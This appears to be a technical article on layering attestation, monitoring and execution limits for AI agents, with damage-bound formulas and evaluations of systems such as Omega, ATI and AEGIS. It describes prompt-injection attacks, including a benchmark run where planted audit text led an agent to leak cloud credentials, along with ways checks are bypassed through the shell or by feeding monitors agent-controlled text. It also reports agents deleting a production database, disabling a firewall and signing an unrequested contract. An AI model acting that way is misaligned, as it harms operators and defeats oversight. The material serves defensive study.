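# Layered defences for AI agents: attestation, behavioural monitoring and limits on damage

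## How an agent is compromised and what three kinds of defence can do

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run programs and call online services for a person or organisation. Operators give agents working credentials because an agent without access can do little, and those credentials stay valid even if the agent begins to act against its operator's intent. Security engineers have three kinds of defence for that situation. Attestation provides signed evidence of which software a machine is running. Behavioural monitoring checks the agent's actions for signs of compromise. Execution limits are rules and caps, applied from outside the model, that restrict what the agent can do and how much. A central question when choosing between designs that combine the three is how much harm remains possible if monitoring misses the compromise.

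*INFUSE* (2026) is a benchmark of attacks on coding agents that can read and write files, run shell commands and reach the internet. It records a run in which an agent working on cryptographic code came across planted text in the style of a security audit. According to the text, no one could change the code before an access review, which included verifying the configuration of the Amazon Web Services credentials. The agent repeated this requirement in its reasoning, opened the credentials file and copied the credentials into a file under version control before returning to its task. An ordinary commit and push would then expose the credentials to everyone who can read the repository. In another run, the agent identified a planted instruction as an injection and carried on with its original task.

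Every permission check along this path passes. Programs access the disk and the network by sending requests, known as system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* explains that the operating system authorises these requests according to who makes them and what they concern. Here the account belongs to a developer who may read her own credentials, edit her own files and push to her own repository, so the kernel allows the requests. A sandbox, which restricts the files, programs and network addresses a process can reach, would have prevented the leak if the credentials file lay outside it. But an agent that deploys code needs some credential inside the sandbox.

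An attacker can compromise an agent through prompt injection, which hides instructions in data the agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes direct injection, where the user types the malicious text, from indirect injection, where the text arrives in a web page, a document or a tool's output. Both work because agents don't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) study agents on shared scientific computing clusters and call a compromised agent a "hijacked authorized agent". It passes authentication because its credentials are valid, and authorisation because its user holds the rights it exercises. Network inspection finds only encrypted traffic to the approved model provider,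 which can carry stolen data.

An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. In *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), Deng, Zhang and colleagues show the agent framework OpenClaw responding to a basic diagnostic request with a series of tool calls that changed the firewall, restarted services and left the system inaccessible. Each call had some justification on its own. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives a milder case, in which an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may be within its permissions, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract.

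### Attestation, monitoring and limits

Attestation lets an operator learn which software and configuration a machine is running, using evidence that another party can check. This evidence consists of measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of files, programs or settings. A hash changes if even one byte of the original changes, and the platform signs the measurements so that altered software cannot pass for the original. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the check runs before the agent acts and compares the model, the code of its tool and a hash of its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) with the approved versions. When the experimenters replaced the system prompt with a hostile one, the undefended system stopped the attack 27% of the time, in the cases where the model refused, while the system with the prompt check stopped it every time.

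The planted text in the *INFUSE* run would change none of those items. The model and tools would still be the approved ones and the system prompt would match its hash, so the attestation would be accurate and would pass while the agent copied the keys. Hashing the documents as well would help little, because the agent reads new material all day and there is no approved version to compare it with. Attestation can also cover less than its recipient assumes. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a design in which the hardware measures a guardrail program at start-up and the developer loads the agent afterwards. A valid attestation is then evidence about the guardrail but not about the agent.

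Behavioural monitoring tracks what the agent does after start-up, including which files it opens, which tools it calls, and how much data it sends and where. Some monitors are classifiers that flag suspicious activity, but they miss some of it and raise some false alarms. Li and colleagues prefer a declared list of permitted behaviour. They use "behavioural attestation" to mean signed evidence of the agent's actions, which a separate verifier checks against that list. They argue that an attacker cannot get an unauthorised action accepted by obfuscating it, because the list either permits the action or does not.

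That argument holds only for actions outside the list, because a harmful action on the list passes. In the coding example, both steps would pass if the task allows the agent to read the credentials file and write to the repository. Deng and colleagues note that attackers frequently break a malicious operation into steps that look benign individually. Monitoring also takes time, so the agent may already have acted by the time the monitor reports a problem. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone because research on prompt injection is still maturing.

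Execution limits apply regardless of why the agent acts. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) arranges typical limits in nested layers: a sandbox around the process, file isolation, network restrictions, and caps on request rates and budgets. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an injection that does little inside a tight sandbox could lead to data theft if the agent has broad access to the file system and to stored credentials. OpenAI uses "effective blast radius" for the harm still possible once the controls are in force, and "maximum completed effect" for the worst thing the agent can complete before a separate person or mechanism has to approve a further step.

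A limit does not prevent harm that falls below its threshold or occurs through routes it does not cover. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits which replies are sent, but by then the agent has already read the records and may disclose them through another permitted route. Tight limits also make the agent less capable, so operators always have a reason to loosen them.

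### When a rule counts as enforced

Whether a limit holds depends on the mechanism that enforces it. The usual test for such mechanisms comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on computers to be shared by people with different security clearances. Anderson's panel was concerned about a user with legitimate access who writes hostile programs, whose position is close to that of a hijacked agent. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the program's user may do.

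Anderson set three requirements for it.

- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that the attacker can alter has no value.
- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and someone must be able to assure that the analysis is complete. Otherwise no one can know that the check works correctly in every case.

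His example of failure was GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off. Treating the operating system itself as the reference monitor would not have rescued the design, because the system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for a complete analysis, and testers had already broken into it several times.

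A rule written into a prompt, such as an instruction never to open credential files, fails all three requirements, for reasons given by Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Ring-0 by Default*. Nothing ensures that the model will follow the rule. The untrusted text that the rule should govern is in the same input and can override it. The rule's effect also depends on a neural network whose behaviour no one can verify. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion because credentials, file permissions and network routes determine what a compromised agent can reach, and a warning in the prompt removes none of them. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites a July 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze that it had acknowledged but that nothing in the execution path enforced.

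The check needs to be outside the model, but Li, Huang and colleagues also found that this is not enough. They tested three command-line coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When the file tool refused to write to a path, the same write could still go through the shell, because the check was only in the file tool. They found a different weakness in monitors that are themselves language models, because the agent controls the text these monitors read when they judge an action.

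Mediation means forcing every relevant action through a checkpoint that can refuse it, and an operator may find it hard to confirm that this is happening. *Bounded Loops* reports such a defect in its own software, where the code did not enforce a limit although everything an operator could inspect was correct. Asking which test fails if someone deletes the enforcement would have exposed the defect.

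Any checkpoint depends on a trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must stay uncompromised for the guarantee to hold. Deng and colleagues assume a base that contains the agent's core program, the hardware, the host operating system, standard cryptographic components and the infrastructure that runs the model, including the model's weights. A modern operating system alone is many times the size of the one Anderson thought too large to certify.

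### A bound on the damage

With these pieces one can derive a damage bound: the most harm of a stated kind that can occur under stated assumptions. The first step is to choose a unit, for instance megabytes leaving the organisation, money spent or records deleted. Let r be the greatest rate at which the agent can cause that harm, over all its channels together. Let T be the detection delay, from the first harmful action to the moment the defender recognises it, and let c be the time the defender then needs to contain the agent. Harm can accumulate only during the period T + c, and never faster than r, so the total cannot exceed r × (T + c). If a cap C also applies to the total, the harm cannot exceed C either. Both statements hold at once, and the smaller figure governs:

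loss ≤ min(C, r × (T + c))

If the monitor never detects the compromise, T has no upper limit and the second term drops out. The loss can then reach C but not exceed it, provided that every harmful action goes through the mechanism that enforces the cap and is counted by it. If there is also no cap, the formula gives no bound on the loss.

The part about time has a long history in network security. Winn Schwartau, a security consultant, named the approach in a journal paper, *Time-based security explained* (Schwartau, 1998), and summarised it in Times Higher Education. Under his rule, a network is secure if its protection lasts longer than detection and reaction take together, and the risk is measured by how long an intruder can act freely. He concluded that defenders should speed up detection and reaction and depend less on protection, because he thought no one could measure its strength.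 The cap in the formula above is a form of protection whose strength an operator can state in advance, so his reason for relying less on protection is weaker where such a cap is available.

To illustrate the formula with invented figures, suppose an agent can send data out at 20 MB per second, the monitor recognises the leak after 1 second, and containment takes another 4. Without a cap on outgoing data, the agent can send 20 × 5 = 100 MB. With a 10 MB cap, it can send only 10 MB. At full speed it reaches the cap in half a second, so even a monitor that recognised the leak instantly would not lower the bound, because containment would still take 4 seconds. Monitoring lowers the bound only when T + c is shorter than C / r.

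Real workloads often require a high cap on outgoing data. If the agent's legitimate job is to send 2,000 MB of results, the operator must set the cap at 2,000 MB or more. With a cap of 2,000 MB, a working monitor lowers the bound on what an attacker can leak to 100 MB, but a monitor that misses the attack leaves it at 2,000 MB. The operator is therefore relying on detection to prevent the other 1,900 MB of possible loss. Monitoring can also keep the loss well below the bound, because an attacker who leaks slowly may take far less than the maximum if the defender notices early.

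T has to be the longest detection time the defender is prepared to count on, because a median describes the typical case and sets no upper limit. The containment time c runs until the harm has stopped. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. Ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and revoking a credential does not halt work already under way.

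*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that gives each agent a budget for damage and updates it atomically, in one indivisible step, before each action executes. If the system updated the budget afterwards, two actions running in parallel could both use the same remaining allowance. The operator also has to know what period the cap C covers, since a cap that resets with every run allows the full amount each time.

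The choice of unit matters most for the credential in the opening example. An access key takes up well under a kilobyte, so a 10 MB cap on outgoing data lets the agent send it thousands of times. The cap limits volume, but a key's value depends on what it gives access to. The useful limits here are on the credential's scope, its lifetime, and whether the agent can read it at all. The formula also works poorly for irreversible actions. One command can delete a database, which makes r so large that no realistic T helps. Only refusing the command before it runs (in effect a cap of zero on that action) or keeping a backup beyond the agent's reach limits the loss.

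### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

Engineers commonly justify using several layers by multiplying their miss rates. If each layer misses an attack with probability mᵢ and the layers fail independently, the attack gets past all of them with a probability equal to the product of the mᵢ, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks would jointly miss 0.1%. But if all three miss exactly the same 10%, the joint miss rate is still 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same issue for AI safety as a whole, where several techniques may share failure modes.

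For two layers that examine the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact joint miss rate:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' separate miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. When ρ is 0, the joint miss rate is p₁ times p₂. If each layer has a 10% miss rate, the joint rate is 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1.

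Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured such correlations for gates that check an agent's proposed actions before they run, using 560 actions that the gates should have blocked. Two language-model gates each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, both gates would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43. A gate made of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% alone, but it and one of the language models both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if they were independent. These figures count an action that a gate escalated to a human as caught. When Yang counted escalations as misses, the contrast remained, and a pair of language models was equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 independent layers.

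This is fairly good evidence that combining different kinds of gate helps against ordinary errors, but weak evidence that it helps against attackers, because no one in the experiment adapted the actions to get past the gates. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even with no attacker involved, the rule gate missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection from a domain its rules did not target.

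Alotaibi and Ahmed did use adaptive attackers, but they tested jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce forbidden text) on older, small models. They stacked seven safeguards. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to interpret, the stack failed more often than estimated from the individual safeguards. The strongest safeguard, a classifier, let through 3% of attacks from one method and 19% from another, so the p in the formula changes with the attack method.

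Attestation, monitoring and limits are very different kinds of mechanism, but combining them does not reduce the chance of a missed attack as much as that difference suggests. For prompt injection, software attestation has a miss rate close to 100%, so multiplying by it barely lowers the combined miss rate. A cap does not belong in that multiplication, because it reduces the size of the loss but not the probability of a miss. The three can also fail together if they share a trusted computing base. If the monitor and the cap both run in the kernel of the agent's own machine, an attacker who takes over that kernel can switch off both, however well each performed when tested alone.

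## Proving which software an agent runs

A machine that an attacker has altered can still report that it runs the approved software. Attestation therefore has to begin below the software in question, in hardware the attacker cannot rewrite. On most servers that hardware is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that signs data with keys that never leave it. Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-TLS*, describe its 24 platform configuration registers, which store evidence of what the machine has loaded. Software cannot write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only extend the register, which combines the old contents with a new measurement:

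new = H(old || measurement)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins the two values end to end.

### From the first hash to the verdict

When the machine starts, the firmware hashes the bootloader and extends a register with the result before running it. The bootloader then does the same with the kernel. A register that starts at zero and is extended with three measurements, m₁, m₂ and m₃, ends with the value H(H(H(0 || m₁) || m₂) || m₃). Changing any component, or the order of the components, produces a different final value.

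The chain works because each component hashes the next one before running it. A malicious kernel can falsify any measurement it makes, but the bootloader has already recorded the kernel's own hash. To hide that entry, the kernel would have to find further inputs that bring the register to the approved value, which is infeasible with a secure hash function. Nothing measures the first component in the chain, so the verifier has to trust it.

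A verifier on another machine then requests the register values and sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The TPM signs the values together with the nonce, and the signed result is called a quote. The verifier checks that the signature comes from a genuine TPM, that the nonce is the one it just sent, and that the registers match the expected values for approved software.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, ran these checks on an emulated TPM, with one register holding a digest that stood for the agent's model. After Sokolov swapped the digest, the quote still had a valid signature but the register no longer matched. An old quote replayed from the good state failed because its nonce was wrong. The quote also covered a hash of the agent's recorded action, so a forged record presented with a genuine quote failed too. The experiment shows that the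 steps work together, but an emulator gives no hardware guarantee, and Sokolov never hashed a real model. Sokolov also points out that attestation moves the question of trust, since the verifier must now rely on the hardware vendor's claims about its own chips.

### Measuring a running Linux system

After start-up, a server may run for months and load thousands of files. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which dates from 2004, continues the chain during that time. As programs execute or read files, the kernel hashes those selected by a policy, writes each hash to a log and extends a TPM register with it. The register holds only one value, so the verifier uses the log to find out which files produced it. The verifier recomputes the register from the log entries, and if the result equals the value the TPM signed, nobody has removed or altered an entry. According to the Linux-IMA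 Wiki, IMA also runs on machines without a TPM, but without the hardware's guarantee that a compromise will be detectable.

Keylime is an open-source system that collects this evidence from many machines, and SUSE (2025) documents its use on a commercial Linux distribution. A program on each machine sends the log and the quotes to a separate verifier at regular intervals. The simplest Keylime policy is a list of approved file hashes. According to Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring*, a machine enters a failed state if a file has the wrong hash or is not on the list.

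*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) measures how quickly this works. The experimenters ran a script that was not on the list. Keylime detected it in under a second, and after about three seconds the other servers had dropped their encrypted connections to the machine. For an attacker who needs both an unlisted program and those connections, T + c in the damage formula is about three seconds, plus any wait for the next check. An agent that follows an injected instruction needs no unlisted program, so T has no limit for that attack.

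Continuous checking also raises false alarms. Sasaki and colleagues summarise experiments by Ruffin and colleagues (2025), in which unexpected operating-system updates made healthy machines fail attestation. The verifier cannot distinguish a legitimate update from tampering until someone adds the new file hashes to the list. The experiments also revealed five weaknesses that let an attacker avoid detection.

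Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, described two limits of IMA's log to the Linux developers. IMA logs each file only once between restarts, so the log is an incomplete history of what ran. And when a program passes a script to an interpreter, IMA may record only the interpreter. Measuring every file that programs read would bring scripts into the log, but Wang expected this to slow the machine unbearably.

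The second limit matters especially for coding agents, which constantly write and run scripts. Even if IMA measured each script, one the agent had just written would have no approved hash. The operator would have to accept frequent alarms or exempt the agent's working directory, which would also exempt any scripts an attacker put there. *PDRIMA* (2025), which proposes a related design for Arm processors, adds that IMA and its extensions all rely on an intact kernel. An attacker who takes control of the kernel after start-up also controls the measurements.

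### Omega: attesting an agent in someone else's cloud

In a commercial cloud, the operator owns the machine, but different companies may supply the model and the tools. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system whose design assumes that the cloud operator could be an attacker. Omega runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor protects from the host. An encrypted channel connects the virtual machine to an Nvidia H100 graphics processor with similar protection, so the host cannot read the model's weights or the user's prompts.

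The simplest design would give each agent its own confidential virtual machine. Bodea and colleagues found that such a machine takes about 18 seconds to start, and the AMD processors they used allow only about 500 per server. Omega instead places many agents inside one machine and separates them by privilege levels that the processor enforces. A trusted monitor with a virtual TPM runs at the highest level. The next level holds the "trusted agent platform", which controls storage, network access and the graphics processor, and an orchestrator, which starts agents and checks their tool calls. The agents and the model run at the lowest level. Agents have no network access of their own and must send every outside message through the platform. An agent in Omega starts in about a tenth of a second.

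To know what produced an answer, a user needs measurements of the platform, the graphics processor, the agent's code, the model and any adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialise a model). Measuring everything for every request would be slow. Attestation took nearly 26 seconds in total: 8.3 for the platform, 15.6 for the model, 1.6 for the agent and about 0.2 for the input and output.

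Most of these components stay the same from one request to the next, and Omega's differential attestation takes advantage of that:

1. The user sends a nonce and checks a signed report on the platform once. The report also contains hashes of the graphics processor's own report and of a public key, which the user and the platform then use to set up an encrypted channel.
2. When an application first runs, Omega measures its code, model, adapters and policy and keeps the results in protected memory.
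3. After each request, Omega measures only the input, the user's policy and the result, and returns them in a report together with the stored measurements.

When the earlier results are already stored, the delay per request falls to roughly the 0.2 seconds for input and output. Bodea and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs about security protocols, to prove that if a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result in the stated configuration. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works, and it covers only the exchange of messages, so it would not reveal a programming error in the orchestrator.

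On a benchmark of web tasks, Omega took 5% to 20% less time per turn than a design with one confidential machine per agent. It was on average 7% slower than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers, which are a lighter form of isolation. These comparisons leave out the time spent calculating measurements.

They also come from a prototype without the hardware privilege levels or the measured start-up. Bodea and colleagues separately estimated the time spent switching between levels and found it negligible, at 0.03% of running time or less. That estimate is good enough for judging speed, but the prototype provides no evidence that the design would keep a hostile agent from reaching the orchestrator, because it lacked the mechanism meant to do so.

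Omega relies on the orchestrator's policy checks to guard against misbehaviour by an attested agent. In tests with planted instructions, an unprotected agent made the harmful call in about 98% of attempts, and with policies in force no harmful call went through without the user's consent. However, Bodea and colleagues had written the policies for those attack scenarios, and the policy for an altered money transfer asks the user to confirm it, so stopping that attack depends on the user noticing the wrong amount.

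Blocking the call also did not fully restore the models' ability to complete the task. The best of three models made the correct call for 99% of prompts in normal operation, 71% with planted instructions, and 81% when the policy was added. The weakest model's rate fell from 76% to 18% with planted instructions and recovered only to 27% with the policy.

Omega's trusted computing base includes more than its small monitor. Policy enforcement also depends on the prototype's platform, which uses Linux, and on the orchestrator, which is a Python program. The full mechanism for checking policies is therefore too large to meet Anderson's requirement that someone be able to analyse all of it, although the monitor alone might meet it.

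### Proof that a guardrail ran

To check an agent with Omega, a user needs approved values for the agent's code. Someone chatting with another person's bot doesn't have these values, because developers usually keep their prompts and code private. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* offers a narrower proof, which measures an open-source program containing the guardrail but not the private agent. Everything that goes into and out of the agent passes through this program. For each response, the hardware signs a document containing the program's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the reply. Anyone can calculate the expected measurement from the published code, so the user doesn't need an auditor.

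The researchers built this for OpenClaw agents on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which isolate a program from the rest of the machine. In simulated cheating, verification detected the tampering in all 10 trials with an altered line of guardrail code, all 100 with an altered byte in the signed document and all 100 with an altered response. Unlike Omega, the design requires trust in the cloud provider, whose software takes the measurements.

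Running inside the enclave made the guardrail and the agent's replies 25% to 38% slower. Producing the signed document took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The bigger drawback was the price of the machine, because the enclave has to keep its entire runtime in memory. It needed a machine that rents for $0.192 per hour, about 18 times the $0.0104 for one that could run an ordinary deployment.

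The researchers warn that the proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety", for three reasons. A guardrail can run exactly as published and still be wrong. In their tests, the content filter Llama Guard 3 recognised only 54% of unsafe examples. A dishonest developer can also study the published guardrail and keep trying until harmful replies get through, each with a valid proof. And if a flaw in the measured program lets the agent execute commands inside the enclave, the agent can bypass the guardrail. The researchers suggest allowing developers to load only prompts, not executable code.

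The experimental setup has another gap, because the agent's model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard both ran on outside services that the program called over the network. The signed document is evidence that the measured program ran, and the program's code specifies which service to call, but neither shows which model the service used to answer. A user who reads "Llama Guard checked this reply" therefore has to trust the company running the service to have used Llama Guard.

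### What each layer adds in Agent Trust Infrastructure

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* applies attestation to requests between agents of different organisations. Any of four layers can refuse a request. The attestation layer checks the model, the tool and the system prompt, and the others check the caller's key, the caller's certificate and each database call the agent makes. Nguyen and Husain, who built the system, added the layers one at a time and measured the share of attacks stopped across 14 cases, with five agent models.

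| Layers in force | Attacks stopped | Largest gains from the added layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | |
| Key | 49% | Outsider without credentials: 20% to 100% |
| + certificate | 61% | Stolen or forged certificate: 56% to 100%; compromised partner: 37% to 93% |
| + attestation | 76% | Replaced model: 0% to 100%; tampered tool: 81% to 100%; edited system prompt: 27% to 100% |
| + policy | 84% | Replayed transaction: 15% to 75%; unauthorised write at another organisation: 16% to 71% |

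The replaced-model case is the strongest argument for attestation in these results. The substitute, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did the work normally, so there was no suspicious behaviour to observe, and only a comparison with the approved model revealed the swap. The 100% result for the poisoned tool is weaker evidence than it appears, because most agents had already refused to go along with the tool. The gain was 19 points, but cases that no layer targeted also moved by 10 to 25 points between runs. The improvement is still believable because the check is ordinary code that gives the same answer each time.

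The overall percentages depend on which attacks Nguyen and Husain chose. Half of the gain from attestation comes from the replaced-model attack alone, and a test set with more prompt injections would have shown a smaller gain. For three of the cases, including the edited prompt, they ran only the baseline and the layer that decided the outcome, and inferred the other results from how the checks work. On the 11 cases they ran in full, the share of attacks stopped rose from 40% to 80%.

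The experiment tests whether the comparisons reach the right decision, but not whether an attacker could falsify what they compare. All eight simulated organisations ran in a single process, and the attestation checks were unsigned comparisons within it. ATI made these checks only when a request entered the federation. If the first agent passed the request on, ATI did not attest the next agent. Nguyen and Husain have also released a package, not used for the measurements above, in which the caller's machine sends a signed report of its configuration. They warn that a compromised machine can send a false report.

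### Four changes to one agent

The differences between these designs become clearer if an attacker makes a single change to an otherwise approved agent.

Omega reveals a replaced model because it measures the model's weights before loading them. On an ordinary Linux server, IMA can reveal the replacement if the weights are in a local file that its policy covers. If the model runs at an outside provider, the operator has no weights to hash. Two of the models in the ATI experiment, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are available only from providers, so for them the experiment must have checked which model the agent was set to call. That check would not reveal that a provider had changed the model behind the same name.

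**An edited tool.** A hash reveals any edit to a tool's file, though IMA may miss a script. ATI's experiment compared only the tool's module and function name. That detects a different function in the tool's place, but apparently not an edit to the body of the approved function that keeps its name. Tools that run as remote services are even harder to verify. Bodea and colleagues list tool attestation as Omega's defence against poisoned tools, but they did not test these attacks because, they say, the design prevents them.

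**An edited system prompt.** ATI compares the prompt's hash directly, and Omega requires prompts to be measured as well as code. A standard IMA setup may miss the edit, because a prompt is often a plain text file and *PDRIMA* mentions a separate IMA extension for such files. Proof-of-guardrail deliberately does not cover the prompt, since it aims to preserve the developer's secrecy. The developer could rewrite the prompt between two replies, and both would carry the same program measurement.

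Attestation does not reveal an injected document in any of the designs. In the ATI experiment, the agents resisted prompt injection 51% of the time without any defence and 52% with all four layers. That resistance came from the models, and two of the five models showed none. Omega's report includes a hash of the user's input, but that only helps to establish later what the user asked for.

### Between the check and the use

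An attestation describes a machine at the moment of measurement, but the user relies on it afterwards, when the software may have changed. Security engineers call this weakness "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU). *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) describes it for small networked devices, where each check hashes the program currently in memory. Malware can infect a device after one check, do its damage and erase itself before the next, and both checks will pass. A nonce does not help, because it proves only that the quote is recent.

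IMA is less vulnerable to this trick because it keeps a cumulative record. If a measured program runs and then deletes itself, its hash stays in the log and in the register until the machine restarts. But the verifier detects it only at the next check. With checks a minute apart and the earlier example's rate of 20 MB per second, an attacker could send out 1,200 MB before then. And if an attacker exploits a flaw in an approved program and changes only its memory, the file on disk keeps its approved hash and no new entry appears in the log.

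Omega has the same limit. Bodea and colleagues assume that a validated component will behave according to its measurement, and they do not try to defend against its later compromise. This leaves out attacks that exploit software bugs and, for agents, prompt injection as well. More frequent checks would not catch prompt injection, because it changes no files. Behavioural attestation addresses that gap by checking the agent's actions.

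## AEGIS: attestation, monitoring and containment on a computing cluster

Li and colleagues built AEGIS to check the actions of AI agents on high-performance computing clusters, where researchers from many projects share machines and storage. A scheduler, Slurm in this case, assigns each job to one or more machines, known as nodes. Clusters usually set file permissions by user, so an agent that analyses data for one project can often read the files of every other project its user belongs to.

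Sharing also gives an attacker several ways to reach the agent. Someone with access to a shared folder can hide instructions in the header of a data file, and someone whose job runs on the same node can leave them in the temporary directory. A compromised tool can return instructions in its output. Hijacked agents can also work together, with one copying data to a shared location and another sending it out. Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against one attack of each kind.

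AEGIS combines signed evidence, monitoring and automatic containment, but it checks the agent's actions only after they happen. The harm it can prevent therefore depends on how quickly it detects a violation and stops the job.

### From profile to verdict

Suppose a researcher submits an agent that analyses genome data using an outside provider's language model. AEGIS first requires a profile that lists the files the agent may read or change, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may run and how much data it may send. The profile also limits running time and memory, and states whether the agent may exchange data with other agents. The researcher can write the profile, adapt a template or have a language model infer it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's Slurm number, so an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive one.

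While the job runs, a collector program on the node records the agent's system calls. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small checked programs inside the kernel. Six probes cover the calls for opening files, reading, writing, connecting to the network, sending data and starting programs. The collector also keeps running totals of the bytes each process reads and writes.

By default, the collector sends a signed bundle to a central verifier every second, containing the log, the totals and a hash of the agent's process state. The verifier issues random challenges so that a node cannot delay a report. It then compares the bundle with the profile and assigns one of five verdicts, from compliant to critical violation.

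The verifier also keeps a graph of the files and addresses that agents use across the cluster. If one agent writes to a path and another reads from it within a set time window, the verifier raises an alert about a possible covert channel. Checking each agent separately could miss such a channel, because each may be acting within its own profile.

A bundle's signature shows which collector produced it, but not that the collector or the kernel below it is intact. Sokolov notes that a record of an agent's actions comes from inside the system whose integrity may be in doubt. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US research organisation MITRE, places behavioural evidence in the top layer of three, above the layers for the hardware platform and the software image. AEGIS supplies only the top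 layer, and Li and colleagues assume the rest of the node is trustworthy.

### Four levels of response

AEGIS passes its verdicts to Slurm, which carries out the response. Li and colleagues define four levels of response. The last column below is an inference from how each response works, since they did not test what an agent could still do at each level.

| Violation | Response | What remains possible |
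|---|---|---|
| Minor | Restrict the agent's processor time and memory | Sending data, perhaps more slowly |
| Moderate | Revoke its access to shared storage | Sending data it has already read |
| Severe | Suspend the job | Use of stolen credentials from elsewhere |
| Critical | Terminate the job and revoke its credentials | Use of data that has already left |

The two milder responses do little against data theft. A program needs very little processor time to send a file, and an agent that has lost access to storage may still have the file's contents in memory. A profile that rates unauthorised network traffic as a minor or moderate violation would therefore let the theft continue after AEGIS detected it.

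### Detection speed and running costs

Li and colleagues ran each of the four attacks three times on a server with 256 processor cores. AEGIS detected the attack in every run, in the first bundle after the injection. The median delay was about 500 milliseconds for each attack, and the median amount of data sent before detection ranged from 50 to 519 bytes.

Most of the delay comes from the timing of the experiment. The attacks began midway through a one-second reporting window, so AEGIS waited half a second for the next bundle and then took a fraction of a millisecond to check it. An attack that starts just after a bundle closes would go unnoticed for nearly a second, so the damage formula should use that longer delay.

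In three of the four attacks, the whole payload had apparently left the real server before AEGIS detected anything. The median amounts sent before detection were 68, 50, 519 and 503 bytes. In a separate controlled test, where all four attacks succeeded in sending data out, the amounts were 68, 50, 519 and 521 bytes. These amounts were small because the experimenters had chosen small payloads.

AEGIS adds little overhead. At the default interval, the verifier added about 0.04% to processor use. The probes added more, slowing a program that only opened files by 24%, one that only read files by 28% and one that only made network connections by 4%. Real programs spend much of their time on other work, so their slowdown should be smaller. In controlled scaling tests with ten agents, overhead ranged from 0.33% for jobs that mainly compute to 3.87% for jobs that mainly read and write. It rose to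 about 4% when 500 agents ran a mixed workload. Li and colleagues regard these scaling figures as trends, not measurements of a deployed system.

AEGIS raised no alerts during tests of six harmless workflows, which had 42 actions in total. In one workflow, an agent sent nearly all the data its budget allowed. Even if those 42 actions were a random sample of normal work, the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7% per action, at 95% confidence. The sample was not random, because the experimenters designed the workflows themselves. On a cluster, a mistaken critical verdict might end a simulation that had been running for days.

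### How much four attacks can show

To find out which parts of AEGIS mattered, Li and colleagues switched off one check at a time in the controlled test. Detection fell from 100% to 75% when they removed the limits on data volume, the check for sensitive files, the correlation between agents, or the signatures (patterns of known injection text). With only rules about file paths, AEGIS detected none of the attacks.

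The test used four attacks, each matched to one check. Removing any single check made AEGIS miss exactly the attack that check was meant to catch. This is good evidence that every check works, but little evidence of how AEGIS would handle a fifth kind of attack, which may have no matching check. The test also didn't include attacks adapted to get around a known profile. Repeating each attack three times adds little evidence, because an unchanged attack should violate the same rules each time.

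The signature result also weakens the case for relying on declared lists of permitted behaviour. In this test, AEGIS caught the compromised tool only by matching a known bad pattern. This signature check is off by default, so the default configuration would have caught three of the four attacks. On the real server, the same kind of attack also broke rules on sensitive files and outgoing data, so AEGIS may have had other ways to catch it there.

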